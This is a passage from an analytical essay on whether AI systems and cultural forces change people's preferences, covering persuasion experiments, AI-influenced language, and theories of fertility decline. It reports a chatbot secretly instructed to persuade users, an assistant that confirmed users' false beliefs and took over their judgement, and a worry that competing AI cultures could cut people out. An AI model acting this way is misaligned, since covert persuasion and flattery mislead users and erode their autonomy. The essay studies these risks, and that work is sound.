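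All these experiments put people into a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do this for eight weeks, only when the topic came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

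Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. One open conversation moved them roughly ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, an estimate that could not be distinguished from zero, while the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

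The hidden effort failed partly because the topic rarely arose. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants in that group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the app. But even among participants who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the topic received over twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their views shifted no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time. Participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

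This is the best evidence against the idea that a company could quietly change its users' politics through passing remarks. It is weaker evidence about subjects that users raise themselves because they want an answer, such as whether to leave a husband. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which spoke favourably of it to some of them. Those people's attitudes became more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later.

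### Borrowed words and borrowed ideas

An AI system can change what people write without changing what they think. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and an AI model wrote up each view as a paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23% of the time, and most edits were tiny. As the title indicates, such help can distort readers' picture of what the writer believes. This could affect norms even if no writer's opinion changed, because someone who judges her neighbours' opinions by their posts might adjust to a view that none of them holds.

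*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, biased writing assistants shifted both the opinions people expressed and the attitudes they held afterwards. Its own study of an opinionated assistant that suggests text as people type offers an explanation. Writers spent less effort searching their memories for something to say and more effort judging and extending what was already on the screen. People who write this way still choose, but from options someone else has selected, as Tom does when he opens his video app.

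Speech is a better test of chatbots' influence on language than writing, because nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses. They estimated how often speakers would have said each word without ChatGPT by combining trends in the use of other words that had previously followed a similar pattern. In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

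Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The experiment shows that people pick up an AI system's words, but the researchers followed participants for only minutes and didn't test whether they also picked up the system's values.

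Another study of unscripted speech, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), found a moderate rise in words associated with AI but could not definitively attribute it to AI. Some of the words may already have been spreading, with AI models amplifying the trend. The rise in "delve" also reversed. By the end of the podcast data, speakers in science and technology were using it 15% less than expected, perhaps because listeners had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. People can reverse an influence once they notice it, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common. A gradual change in what people value would probably be harder to notice than the spread of these words.

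Evidence on whether AI makes people's ideas more alike is mixed. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI story ideas improved individual stories but made different writers' stories more similar. Each writer had good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety showed only when the stories were compared. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) looked for the same effect in student essays and found none. AI access raised the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written by 22.2 percentage points in the first session. In a second session, when students appear to have written without AI, the difference was only 0.7 points, so they seem to have kept little of the AI's style.

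Homogenization is also hard to measure. Researchers often judge how alike two texts are by turning each into a list of numbers called an embedding and comparing the lists. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that this comparison reflects the texts' length before it reflects how similar they are. If AI help makes everyone's essays a similar length, the comparison could make their ideas look more alike than they are.

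### Wanting more and liking less

A few experiments measure preferences more directly, and the clearest concerns the desire for AI company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted an AI model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

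At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet after the month, people with the warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with the cold ones, and they felt sadder when conversations ended. A single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on later interest in AI companionship. A month with the warm versions brought no detectable benefit to people's emotional or social health.

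This is good evidence that a system can change how much people want to use it. However, the study measured intentions rather than behaviour, and did so at the end of the four weeks, so it is unclear how long the effect would last. Some of the gap may also have come from cold versions putting people off. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on ratings of single conversations, which is when warmth appeals most. A developer could therefore select for warmth because people enjoy it on the first day, and only later find that it had increased their demand for AI companionship.

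In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked with an AI model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some participants used a model that could draw on earlier conversations or their answers to a long questionnaire, while others used one with no information about them. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than this personal information did. This fits the small effect of tailoring on political persuasion. It also suggests that daily use alone could shift many people's attitudes to AI, even if the model had no information about them individually.

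### What happens in real conversations?

*Who's in Charge?*, led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with its assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers used AI models to look for conversations that could give users false beliefs, conversations in which users handed moral judgements over to Claude, and conversations in which they handed over decisions or actions that expressed their values. They separately checked for signs that harm had followed, such as regret. Over 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale.

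Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these cases daily. The assistant usually created this risk by agreeing with what a user already suspected, and rarely by inventing something. Some users feared that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and the assistant told them they were right. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

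Actual harm was even rarer. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, then regretted it. One said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user had demonstrably made a moral judgement that went against their own values, the category closest to a change in what people want.

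That null result deserves only modest weight. The method depended on people showing signs of harm in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed might have no regret to express. It was also limited to single conversations, so it would miss a change that took months. The study measures how often people hand over judgement, but not how many of them later want different things because of it.

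Its findings on user ratings bear on whether selection would favour such conversations. Users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the share of thumbs-up was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk than for conversations in general. The share was also above average where users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values, presumably because those users knew that something had gone wrong. A company that kept whatever its users rated highly would therefore tend to remove only the errors that users notice.

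Anthropic trains its models using a preference model, a separate AI model that scores possible replies, as well as raw thumbs-up ratings. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked at random.

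## How can a preference for fewer children spread?

Over the past 200 years, people of very different religions, languages and economies have come to limit themselves to about two children or fewer, as *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) describes. This is surprising because a preference for small families should die out if every child copies its mother. Suppose half the women in a village want four children, the other half want two, and all of them get their wish. Two-thirds of the next generation will grow up in large families, so the share who want two children would fall from a half to a third in one generation, and to a fifth in the next.

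Rising wealth makes the fall in birth rates more surprising, because we would expect animals with more food to have more young. Modern contraception didn't start the fall. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, point out that it began in Europe about two centuries before the pill went on sale.

Colleran suggests studying the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility separately, since each may have different causes. Someone has to want a small family before anyone can copy her, so imitation explains the spread and maintenance of low fertility better than its origin.

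### Investment, prestige and kin

One explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can invest more in each. Where good jobs require long schooling, two well-educated children may do better than five who left school at twelve. Economists make similar arguments, but the evolutionary version adds that such children might eventually leave more descendants. Colleran finds no evidence that small families gain extra grandchildren or great-grandchildren at any point. Parents may instead be following an old habit of seeking wealth and status for their children, which used to bring more descendants but no longer does. This explanation doesn't require couples to imitate each other, because each could respond separately to the same change in what schooling pays.

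Prestige bias, the tendency to copy admired people, offers a second explanation. Far fewer people can run a company than can become parents, and those who do have often delayed or given up having children to get there. Their position makes them visible, and people who imitate them may end up with small families without ever having decided that small families are better. Teachers are similarly visible to their pupils. In a model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman that Colleran reviews, parents pass on only a liking for education. Their children then spend more time with teachers, and a preference for small families spreads along with schooling. A later model in the same series adds neighbouring groups, and less educated people in it adopt the preference at a lower level of schooling than they would have needed on their own.

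In the third account, preferences change because people talk less with their relatives. *Influences on Communication about Reproduction* (Newson, Postmes and colleagues, 2006) proposes that relatives encourage one another to have children slightly more than friends and colleagues do, since relatives share genes. People who move away for study or work spend less of their time with relatives, so they hear less of this encouragement. Over many conversations, even a small difference could change what a community considers normal. The paper gives the example of a belief that each child needs its own bedroom, which stops a couple with a three-bedroom house from having a third child. Marta's second bedroom, which looked like only a matter of rent, may therefore also depend on a norm.

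To test the first step of this argument, Newson and colleagues asked 379 women to read a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. In one version, Nicola and her husband have good careers and fear that a baby would spoil their carefree life. The women gave advice as Barbara, who was Nicola's mother for some readers and her friend for others. Those advising a daughter were more inclined than those advising a friend to favour whichever choice better served Nicola's reproductive success, whether that meant having a baby soon or waiting. But the women were playing a role, and the experiment didn't follow real conversations or births.

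### The field evidence

Field studies raise problems for all three accounts. Alvergne and Stevens report that there is no direct causal evidence yet for prestige bias in the spread of smaller families. Modern contraception has often spread slowly where fertility has only begun to fall, though we would expect it to spread quickly if people were eagerly copying their most successful neighbours. The evidence for social influence is better later in the decline. In rural Poland, for example, a woman's community and social network predicted family size and contraceptive use better than her individual circumstances did.

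*Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera, 2022) tested whether the middle classes were copying the rich during Chile's rapid fertility decline. It studied 6,802 women born between 1961 and 1970, who had 2.7 children on average. Women of higher status had fewer. The researchers reasoned that if copying were happening, women just below the top should have timed their births in much the same way as women at the top, but they didn't. The highest-status women tended to start in their early thirties and finish by about 37. The average gap between births was 3.1 years in the top tenth and 3.9 years in the middle of the scale.

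Varas Enríquez and colleagues conclude that their results slightly favour investment. Their caution is justified because they measured status in 2013, years after most of the births, and a single survey can't show one group following another with a delay. Women could also copy the size of a rich family without copying the timing of its births.

The evidence on kin fits the theory less well. Relatives do seem to become less prominent in people's social networks as economies modernise, as found in Colleran's later study, *Market integration reduces kin density in women's ego-networks in rural Poland* (2020). But it is less clear that relatives push for more births. According to Alvergne and Stevens, women in one Tanzanian study were more likely to use contraception if they had maternal relatives around, and in Gambia the presence of kin made no difference. *Family and Fertility*, a study of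 second births in Britain, also calls the evidence that kin send more pro-birth messages rather limited.

Relatives can also compete. *Resources modify the associations between kin and fertility in historical Finland* (Salonen, Lahdenperä and colleagues, 2026) used church records of people born between 1752 and 1879. In landowning families, people with a living maternal grandmother or younger sisters at age 15 later had more children, but people with living siblings married later. In landless families, having siblings was not associated with the number of children people had. Inheritance and childcare could explain these patterns even if relatives gave no advice about having children.

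Researchers also disagree about how much other people influence the number of children someone wants. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* notes that countries at the same level of development can have very different fertility, which many scholars take as a sign that ideas spread between people. But *A data-driven approach shows that individuals' characteristics are more important* found that people's own characteristics are better predictors of how many children they want than their social networks are. This finding doesn't rule out social learning, since people's religion or education partly reflects whom they learned from earlier.

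The accounts are also hard to separate, because people can treat the same small family as a fashion to follow or as evidence about how to live. If a woman decides to have two children after seeing that a lawyer with two lives well, she has both copied a prestigious person and drawn a sensible conclusion about the benefits of a small family.

Alvergne and Stevens raise a different problem: people change their minds. Models of cultural evolution borrow from genetics, where nobody loses a trait she has inherited. But about one in five women who have used modern contraception stop while still wanting to avoid pregnancy, most often because of side effects. They tell their friends, and many women rely more on friends than on clinics for information. In Nigeria, myths about contraception were more common in communities where more people used it, which suggests the myths begin with real experiences.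 Across 31 low- and middle-income countries, fertility was more closely correlated with stopping because of side effects than with the share of women who had ever used a modern method. The correlation is crude, but it fits the idea that social learning can slow a fall in births as well as spread it.

Using contraception doesn't always mean wanting few children, either. In rural Gambia, women use it to recover between births so that they can have more children later. Counting users is therefore a poor way to track the preference for fewer children. Changed incentives probably did much to start the decline in fertility, and learning from other people probably spread it further, but the evidence from field studies for learning is stronger in the late stages than in the early ones.

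### How much copying would it take?

A toy model gives a sense of the obstacle. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Let p be the share of people who prefer a small family, and let s be the reproductive cost, the fraction by which their number of children falls short of other people's. Two children against three gives s = 1/3. If children learned only from their parents, the share in the next generation would be

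p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − sp)

The numerator counts the children of parents who prefer small families, and the denominator counts all children. The fraction is always lower than p unless all parents already have the same preference.

Now let young people also learn from others. Each meets one person at random, and b is the net fraction of mixed meetings in which the person who wanted a large family comes to want a small one. The share becomes

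p″ = p′ + b p′(1 − p′)

When the preference is rare, almost everyone its holders meet disagrees with them, so p″ is close to p(1 − s)(1 + b). The preference spreads if (1 − s)(1 + b) is greater than 1. If its holders have two children and everyone else has three, b must exceed 0.5, which means that every two young people raised with the preference must, on average, win over more than one other person.

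A preference that is already common has an easier time. Its holders then have nearly as many children as the average family, because most families are small. For s = 1/3, the model gives these results:

| Value of b | What happens to the small-family preference |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | It shrinks from any starting share |
| 0.4 | It grows if more than 60% of people hold it, and otherwise shrinks |
| 0.45 | It grows if more than 30% of people hold it, and otherwise shrinks |
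| 0.6 | It grows from any starting share |

A preference that needed a strong push to start spreading could therefore survive with a weaker push. Other models make its survival less likely. In one by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, which Colleran also reviews, children copy their parents' preferences faithfully and large families eventually become dominant. Small families last only if transmission is less faithful and new ways of life that suit them keep appearing.

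The toy model is also far too slow. Even with b = 1, where every mixed meeting produces a convert, a preference that starts at 1% takes 14 generations to pass 50%. Chile's birth rate fell from about 36 per 1,000 people around 1960 to 17 by 2000. Conversions from one person to the next can't explain so fast a fall. Either something changed the choices of many people at once, as the state's family planning programme in Chile may have done, or a few people each influenced very many others. A teacher can win over ten pupils, so b can be well above 1 while a preference is rare. If b were 3, the share would go from 1% to 48% in four generations.

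### An AI system as everyone's teacher

A chatbot can teach hundreds of millions of people, so it could in principle change b more than any schoolteacher or celebrity. We can only guess whether it would raise or lower b.

Suppose Nicola now asks a chatbot whether to have a baby. If Newson and colleagues are right, she has replaced an adviser who hopes for grandchildren with one that has no such stake. The chatbot may also have learned mostly from the writing of educated people in low-fertility countries, and may present their caution about money, careers and readiness as common sense. Both the change of adviser and this training would raise b. An AI tutor that keeps young people in education longer would also raise b, even if it never mentioned children, much as the teachers do in Ihara and Feldman's model.

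But a chatbot that mostly agrees with its users would encourage Nicola if she leaned towards a baby and discourage her if she didn't. That would harden opinions without moving the average much. A company or government could also train a system to speak warmly of family life, and a religious community could give its children an AI tutor that teaches the community's values. The children would then get the benefits of modern teaching while meeting fewer outsiders. Old-order Anabaptists such as the Amish already keep large families in a low-fertility country partly by limiting outside influence, and an AI tutor might let less isolated groups do something similar.

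A small change in b could determine whether the preference for small families spreads or declines. If half the population holds it, that share grows at b = 0.45 and shrinks at b = 0.4, but by less than one percentage point per generation in either case. An AI system would need a much larger effect on b to matter within a lifetime. Raising b from 0.45 to 0.9 would add about 11 percentage points in one generation. Passing remarks probably couldn't do that, since eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions very little in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Advice that people ask for while they are deciding is more likely to have such an effect.

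### Hanson's cultural drift

In the toy model, a society suffers no penalty for adopting a harmful norm. The economist Robin Hanson argues that real societies used to suffer one, but now largely don't. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving, where a driver stays on the road if she can see it clearly, steer quickly and keep her speed down. Similarly, he argues, a culture stays adaptive if there are many different cultures, failure has serious consequences, and neither the world nor the culture changes too fast.

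Hanson thinks these conditions held in 1700. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that most people then lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. War, famine and disease were constant threats. A village that adopted a ruinous marriage custom would shrink, and its neighbours would absorb it. Customs and the world around them changed slowly.

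Since then, nation-states have merged the villages into a couple of hundred national cultures, and Hanson believes that the world's elites now share a single one. Peace and wealth keep badly adapted cultures alive. The world economy now doubles in under twenty years instead of about a thousand. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Harmful norms therefore arise faster and last longer. Hanson is worried about norms that people enforce on one another, such as when to marry or how long to study, because one person can't easily try out an alternative. He doesn't claim that all progress has stopped, since a firm can still try a new machine by itself, and others will copy it if it works.

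Low fertility is Hanson's main example. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists nine ways old habits may now misfire. People still seek status, but status now requires long education and city life, which conflict with having children. Pensions have replaced children as security in old age. Hanson asked five AI language models how much longer such misfires would last now than in the past, and the median answer was about 5.5 times. At that rate, a problem that once took 50 years to correct would now take 275. These answers are language models' guesses and shouldn't count as evidence for the thesis.

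### Is selection really broken?

Critics have asked why Hanson doesn't count high-fertility groups as the cure. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* notes that he expects groups such as the Amish to replace today's dominant culture over a few centuries if they keep growing. Natural selection is supposed to work this way, with some cultures shrinking and others taking their place. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, and that Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to resist its replacement by a Christian one. He added that the fall of a culture this widespread would probably be very destructive. These worries are reasonable grounds for defending one culture against its competitors, but they don't show that selection has failed.

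Selection between cultures may also be stronger than Hanson thinks. Cultures compete for migrants and imitators, and Colleran suggests that low fertility could help them do so. When a country's birth rate falls, it has more workers per dependent child for a while and often grows richer. People then move there or copy its way of life. If this is right, the small-family norm has been spreading partly because societies that adopted it did well, and Hanson has mistaken this kind of selection for a lack of selection. The norm could still cause trouble later, when the workers retire.

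People can correct a mistake without waiting for selection to eliminate the cultures that made it. A woman whose injections cause heavy bleeding can stop taking them and warn her friends. Societies can also correct mistakes deliberately, through research, argument and law. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a writer who mostly sympathises with Hanson, is pessimistic about such deliberate efforts. It argues that most attempts by national governments to engineer a culture have failed, often with terrifying results, and that few people today would accept the remedies that might work, such as creating many isolated communities. Hanson allows that deliberate control might one day replace natural selection of cultures, but thinks it would take radical change.

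I find the objection stronger for some norms than for others. People quickly drop a habit when it harms them. The woman with the injections has good reason to stop, but Tom, who prefers travel and his band, isn't harmed in any way that would make him reconsider. Any harm from his choice falls mainly on other people, decades later. Correcting that kind of norm takes public agreement that something is wrong, and many people don't think low fertility is a problem.

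They may be right, because in this debate a "maladaptive" way of life is one that leaves fewer successors, not necessarily a bad one. Hanson answers that "maladaptive lineages go away", so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. This gives Tom no reason to change unless he has such plans. Even then, having descendants wouldn't be enough, since a lineage could survive for centuries after abandoning everything its founders cared about. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out a circularity in Hanson's position. He wants to save parts of modern culture from natural selection, but on his account, that culture is in danger because it resisted natural selection.

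### Could competing AI cultures fix it?

Hanson is somewhat more hopeful in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*. Most people don't want markets to control marriage or child-rearing, but they seem fairly willing to let markets control AI systems. If AI systems reach roughly human ability before civilisation declines, firms could run many of them with different cultures, and competition would weed out the failures, restoring variety and strong selection. Hanson thinks this could be prevented if people love AI systems so much that they protect them from competition, or fear them so much that they force them to follow human culture.

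A commenter below the essay objects that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several things. A culture can be good at spreading, it can help its members have children, or, if it belongs to an AI system, it can make money for the system's owner. Markets would select for making money. Another commenter asks why people would want more adaptive AI cultures at all, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out.

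That second objection seems decisive to me unless Hanson can say what would keep people in the cultures he proposes. His proposal might well produce vigorous cultures of AI systems, but these could spread whether or not people prospered. Kulveit and colleagues describe almost the same development as a way for people to lose their influence. Hanson fears the constraint of making AI systems follow human values, but it is one of the few things that could give those cultures a reason to serve people they no longer needed.

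## Did birth rates fall because of costs or because people wanted other things?

The American fertility rate fell from slightly more than 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to 1.62 in 2023. No famine, war or one-child law caused this decline. Fertility is also low across the rest of the rich world, so this is probably the best-studied case of a large change that people made through their own choices. If the cost of raising children caused the decline, lowering that cost should reverse it, but if people came to want other things, the decline is a precedent for a population shrinking because its preferences changed.

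### Children on a budget

Economists usually start from a model that Gary Becker proposed in 1960. A couple has limited time and money, and children compete for both with everything else the couple might enjoy. A version adapted from Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, fits on one line. Let w be what the couple would earn if they worked full-time, n the number of children, t the share of working time that any child takes, x the extra share they choose to spend on each child's upbringing, and e the money they spend on each. What they have left for everything else is

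w − n × [w(t + x) + e]

The term in brackets is the price of a child. For a couple who could earn $100,000 a year, each child might take 5% of their time for basic care, another 5% for homework and swimming lessons, and $10,000 in cash. The price is then $20,000 per child, and with two children they have $60,000 left. If their pay doubles, the price rises to $30,000, because they give up twice as much income for each hour at home. They can afford more children, but each one is more expensive, so the model doesn't determine whether richer couples will have larger families.

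In this model, births can fall because children become more expensive or because something else becomes more enjoyable or better paid. Both are changes in incentives, because a couple would still choose as many children as before if prices and alternatives returned to what they were.

### Did children become too expensive?

In a published comment on Mahler and colleagues, Melissa Kearney recounts what she, Levine and Pardue found in 2022 about the decline in American births. Births did not fall more in places where childcare spending had risen more, where women's pay had risen more relative to men's, or where people had more student debt. Such comparisons would miss a cost that rose everywhere at once, but they are evidence against these common cost explanations.

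In *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, Kearney and Levine (2025) followed successive generations of women through their childbearing years in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and the United States. In all six countries, nearly half or more of the women in the youngest groups had no children at 30, according to NBER. American women born between 1973 and 1977 had an average of 2.21 children, and later generations have had progressively fewer by the same ages. A recession or a jump in rents should affect women of 25 and 35 in the same year and then fade. A decline that appears early in women's lives and grows with each generation suggests a more lasting cause.

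However, women who are childless at 30 may still have children later. The economist Claudia Goldin (2025) reports in *The Downside of Fertility* that 28% of American women graduates born in 1955 never had a child, compared with only 17.5% of those born in 1974, even though the later group also started late.

Governments have also tried to lower the price of a child. Kearney and Levine (2026), in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*, review the results:

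| Measure | Estimated effect on births |
|---|---|
| Cash that raises a household's budget by 10% | 0.5% to 4.1% more births |
| Expansions of paid leave in California, Norway, Sweden and Austria | No effect on completed fertility |
| $280 billion for early education and childcare in the United States | Fertility rate rises from 1.62 to 1.64 |
| Housing credit won by lottery in one's 20s instead of one's 30s, in Brazil | Higher completed fertility |

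Even at the top of the cash range, giving $8,500 to American households with women of childbearing age would raise the fertility rate only to about 1.69, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet Mahler and colleagues cite a calculation by the economist David Weil that $5,300 a year for each child under 18 would restore replacement fertility. Both estimates draw on the same 2020 review of studies but assume different payments to different households. The large gap between them is a reason not to trust either very far.

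Weak policy effects don't prove that tastes have changed. The couple in the example pay $20,000 per child every year, so a bonus of a few thousand dollars covers little of the cost. Short studies can also mismeasure a policy's effect. *The economics of fertility in high-income countries* (2025) quotes Kearney and Levine's point that an 18-year-old may build a new benefit into her plans without having a baby for ten years, while a woman of 33 has already settled on a career and a way of life. A study of the next two years' births would miss the younger woman's response. It could also credit the policy with an extra birth when a mother only had her second child earlier than she otherwise would have.

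The Brazilian lottery avoids some of these problems because it changed people's options early in adulthood and researchers could count the children they eventually had. Its result suggests that somebody like Marta, who wanted a child but couldn't pay for a second bedroom, might have had the child if help had come in time. In the 2000s, a $10,000 rise in house prices increased births among American homeowners by 5% but reduced them among non-owners by 2.4%.

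### What "shifting priorities" means

Since short-term changes in prices and incomes explain little of the decline, Kearney and Levine propose an explanation they call "shifting priorities", in which parenthood has a smaller place in young adults' plans. Careers have become central to more people's identities, travel is easier, religion has declined, and parents face higher expectations. People also influence one another. Kearney and Levine cite a study in which workers whose colleagues had fewer children went on to have fewer themselves.

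The term "shifted priorities" covers both explanations, changed costs and changed wants. Kearney and Levine define it as a change in values that may reflect "evolving opportunities and constraints" as well as norms and culture. A woman with exactly the same tastes as her mother could therefore have shifted priorities because her job pays better and flights are cheaper. Kearney accepts this in her comment on Mahler and colleagues, where she writes that young adults needn't like children any less than earlier generations did.

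It is also partly a name for whatever short-term prices and incomes don't explain, which includes changed tastes, better alternatives, new norms, costs that rose gradually everywhere, and factors nobody has measured. Kearney and Levine acknowledge that economists avoid explaining behaviour by preferences because that "can explain virtually anything".

To show directly that tastes have changed, researchers would have to hold other circumstances constant. They could ask people of the same age in successive generations to judge the same imaginary lives, with the same income, home and partner, and see whether adding a child made a life less appealing than it used to. Kearney, Wilson and Barson (2026), in *Marriage, Children, and Life Priorities*, have done about half of this. Their survey of nearly 8,000 American adults included an experiment in which people judged how satisfying various lives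 would be. The features of each life varied at random, which separates the appeal of children from the appeal of the house or marriage that often comes with them.

Never-married, childless people aged 25 to 34 thought that a fulfilling relationship, a fulfilling career, ample money and owning a home would each add much more to a life than children would. They thought children would make a life without a fulfilling relationship worse.

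This is the best evidence so far that many young Americans make having children a low priority for reasons other than money. But nobody ran the same experiment in 1985, so it can't show that the priority has fallen. People who are still single and childless at 30 may also be those who already cared least about having children. Parents in the survey who had been married thought children made life better, but they may have believed this before having children or come to believe it afterwards.

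### Wanting a child but not the risk

The finding about relationships fits Goldin's explanation, in which women can keep wanting children but have fewer. She argues that women gained control over their education, careers and fertility, while too few men could be relied on to share the work at home.

Her model, slightly rearranged, works like this. A woman with a degree earns W if she has no child, or if she has one and the father does his share. If he doesn't, she has to take a less demanding job that pays w. She can't tell in advance what he will do, but she knows the fraction d of men who are dependable. If a child is worth K to her, she has one when

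K > (1 − d) × (W − w)

The right-hand side is the pay she can expect to lose. Suppose K is $15,000 a year, her job pays $90,000, the easier one pays $50,000, and 70% of men are dependable. The expected loss is $12,000, which is less than K, so she has the child. If the better job's pay rises to $110,000, the expected loss rises to $18,000 and she doesn't have the child, although she wants one as much as before. If 80% of men were dependable, the expected loss would fall back to $12,000 and she would have the child. A man who intends to help may still remain childless because he can't prove it to her beforehand.

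Goldin traces the start of this change in the United States to the contraceptive pill, which most young single women could not get until the late 1960s or early 1970s. Women could then put off marriage without putting off sex, and many used the time to train for a profession. The female share of law and medical students tripled between 1972 and 1982.

Goldin also compares twelve countries. In Japan, women did 3.1 more hours of housework and care a day than men, and the fertility rate in 2019 was 1.36. In Sweden, the difference was 0.8 hours and the rate was 1.7. She thinks the speed of economic growth helps to explain the contrast. Where incomes rose very fast after the 1950s, as in Japan, Korea and Italy, daughters had much to gain from the new economy, while sons had more to gain from keeping their fathers' arrangements at home.

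The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Goldin chose six of the countries for their moderate fertility and six for their very low fertility, and picking from the two ends tends to exaggerate a correlation. Her account also explains the older declines better than the latest one. *The Rise of Female Autonomy and the Decline of Fertility* (2026) offers it as a reason for the initial declines, and Swedish and Danish births have fallen since about 2010 even though couples there share housework more equally than most.

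If Goldin is right about the earlier period, births fell while women were gaining control over their own lives. A falling birth rate alone is therefore weak evidence that people are losing control.

### Keeping up with other people's children

Parents spend a lot of time and money on each child and then complain that children cost too much. Mahler and colleagues argue that this happens because parents care how their children's education compares with other children's. Each family that pays for a tutor raises the standard for the rest, who then pay for tutors as well. As a result, every family spends more on each child, but the children rank roughly where they did before.

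In the simplest form of the model, with identical parents who invest only time, the number of children they choose is

n = [a − b/(1 − χ)] / [t(1 + a)]

Here a is how much parents care about having more children, b is how much they care about each child's education, t is the share of their time any child takes, and χ is the strength of the comparison. For example, if a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and t = 0.1, parents have 2 children with no comparison (χ = 0) and about 1.67 with χ = 0.2. In both cases their wish for children, a, is the same and they devote a third of their time to children in total, but with the comparison each child gets more of that time.

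There is good evidence from South Korea that families influence one another's spending. About 80% of schoolchildren there take private lessons after school, and some provinces ordered cramming schools to close by a set hour, which mainly affected rich families. Using those curfews, researchers estimated that when the top 15% of households changed their spending on lessons by 10%, poorer households changed theirs in the same direction by about half a percentage point of their budgets, of which lessons had taken up about 6%. For the United States, Mahler and colleagues have only correlations. Counties where poorer people have more well-off Facebook friends have lower birth rates. A county at the 75th percentile on this measure has 53.6 births per 1,000 women, compared with 58.4 at the 25th percentile, but those counties probably differ in many other ways.

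Kearney doubts that competition is the main reason American parents do so much for their children. Mothers in states with fiercer competition for college places also spend more time on recreation and travel with their children, which looks more like a general norm of intensive parenting than competition for places. Weil, in another comment, adds that people also compare holidays, careers and bodies, and that these comparisons draw time and money away from having children. He notes that comparison could raise births if parents took pride in large families. Births have also fallen among the many Americans who never go to college.

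AI could raise or lower birth rates through this mechanism. In the discussion of the paper, the economist Tatyana Deryugina suggested that if AI helps less skilled workers most, raising a successful child would become cheaper and births might rise. Cheap AI tutoring could have the same effect, unless parents responded by expecting even more of each child.

### How many children do people want?

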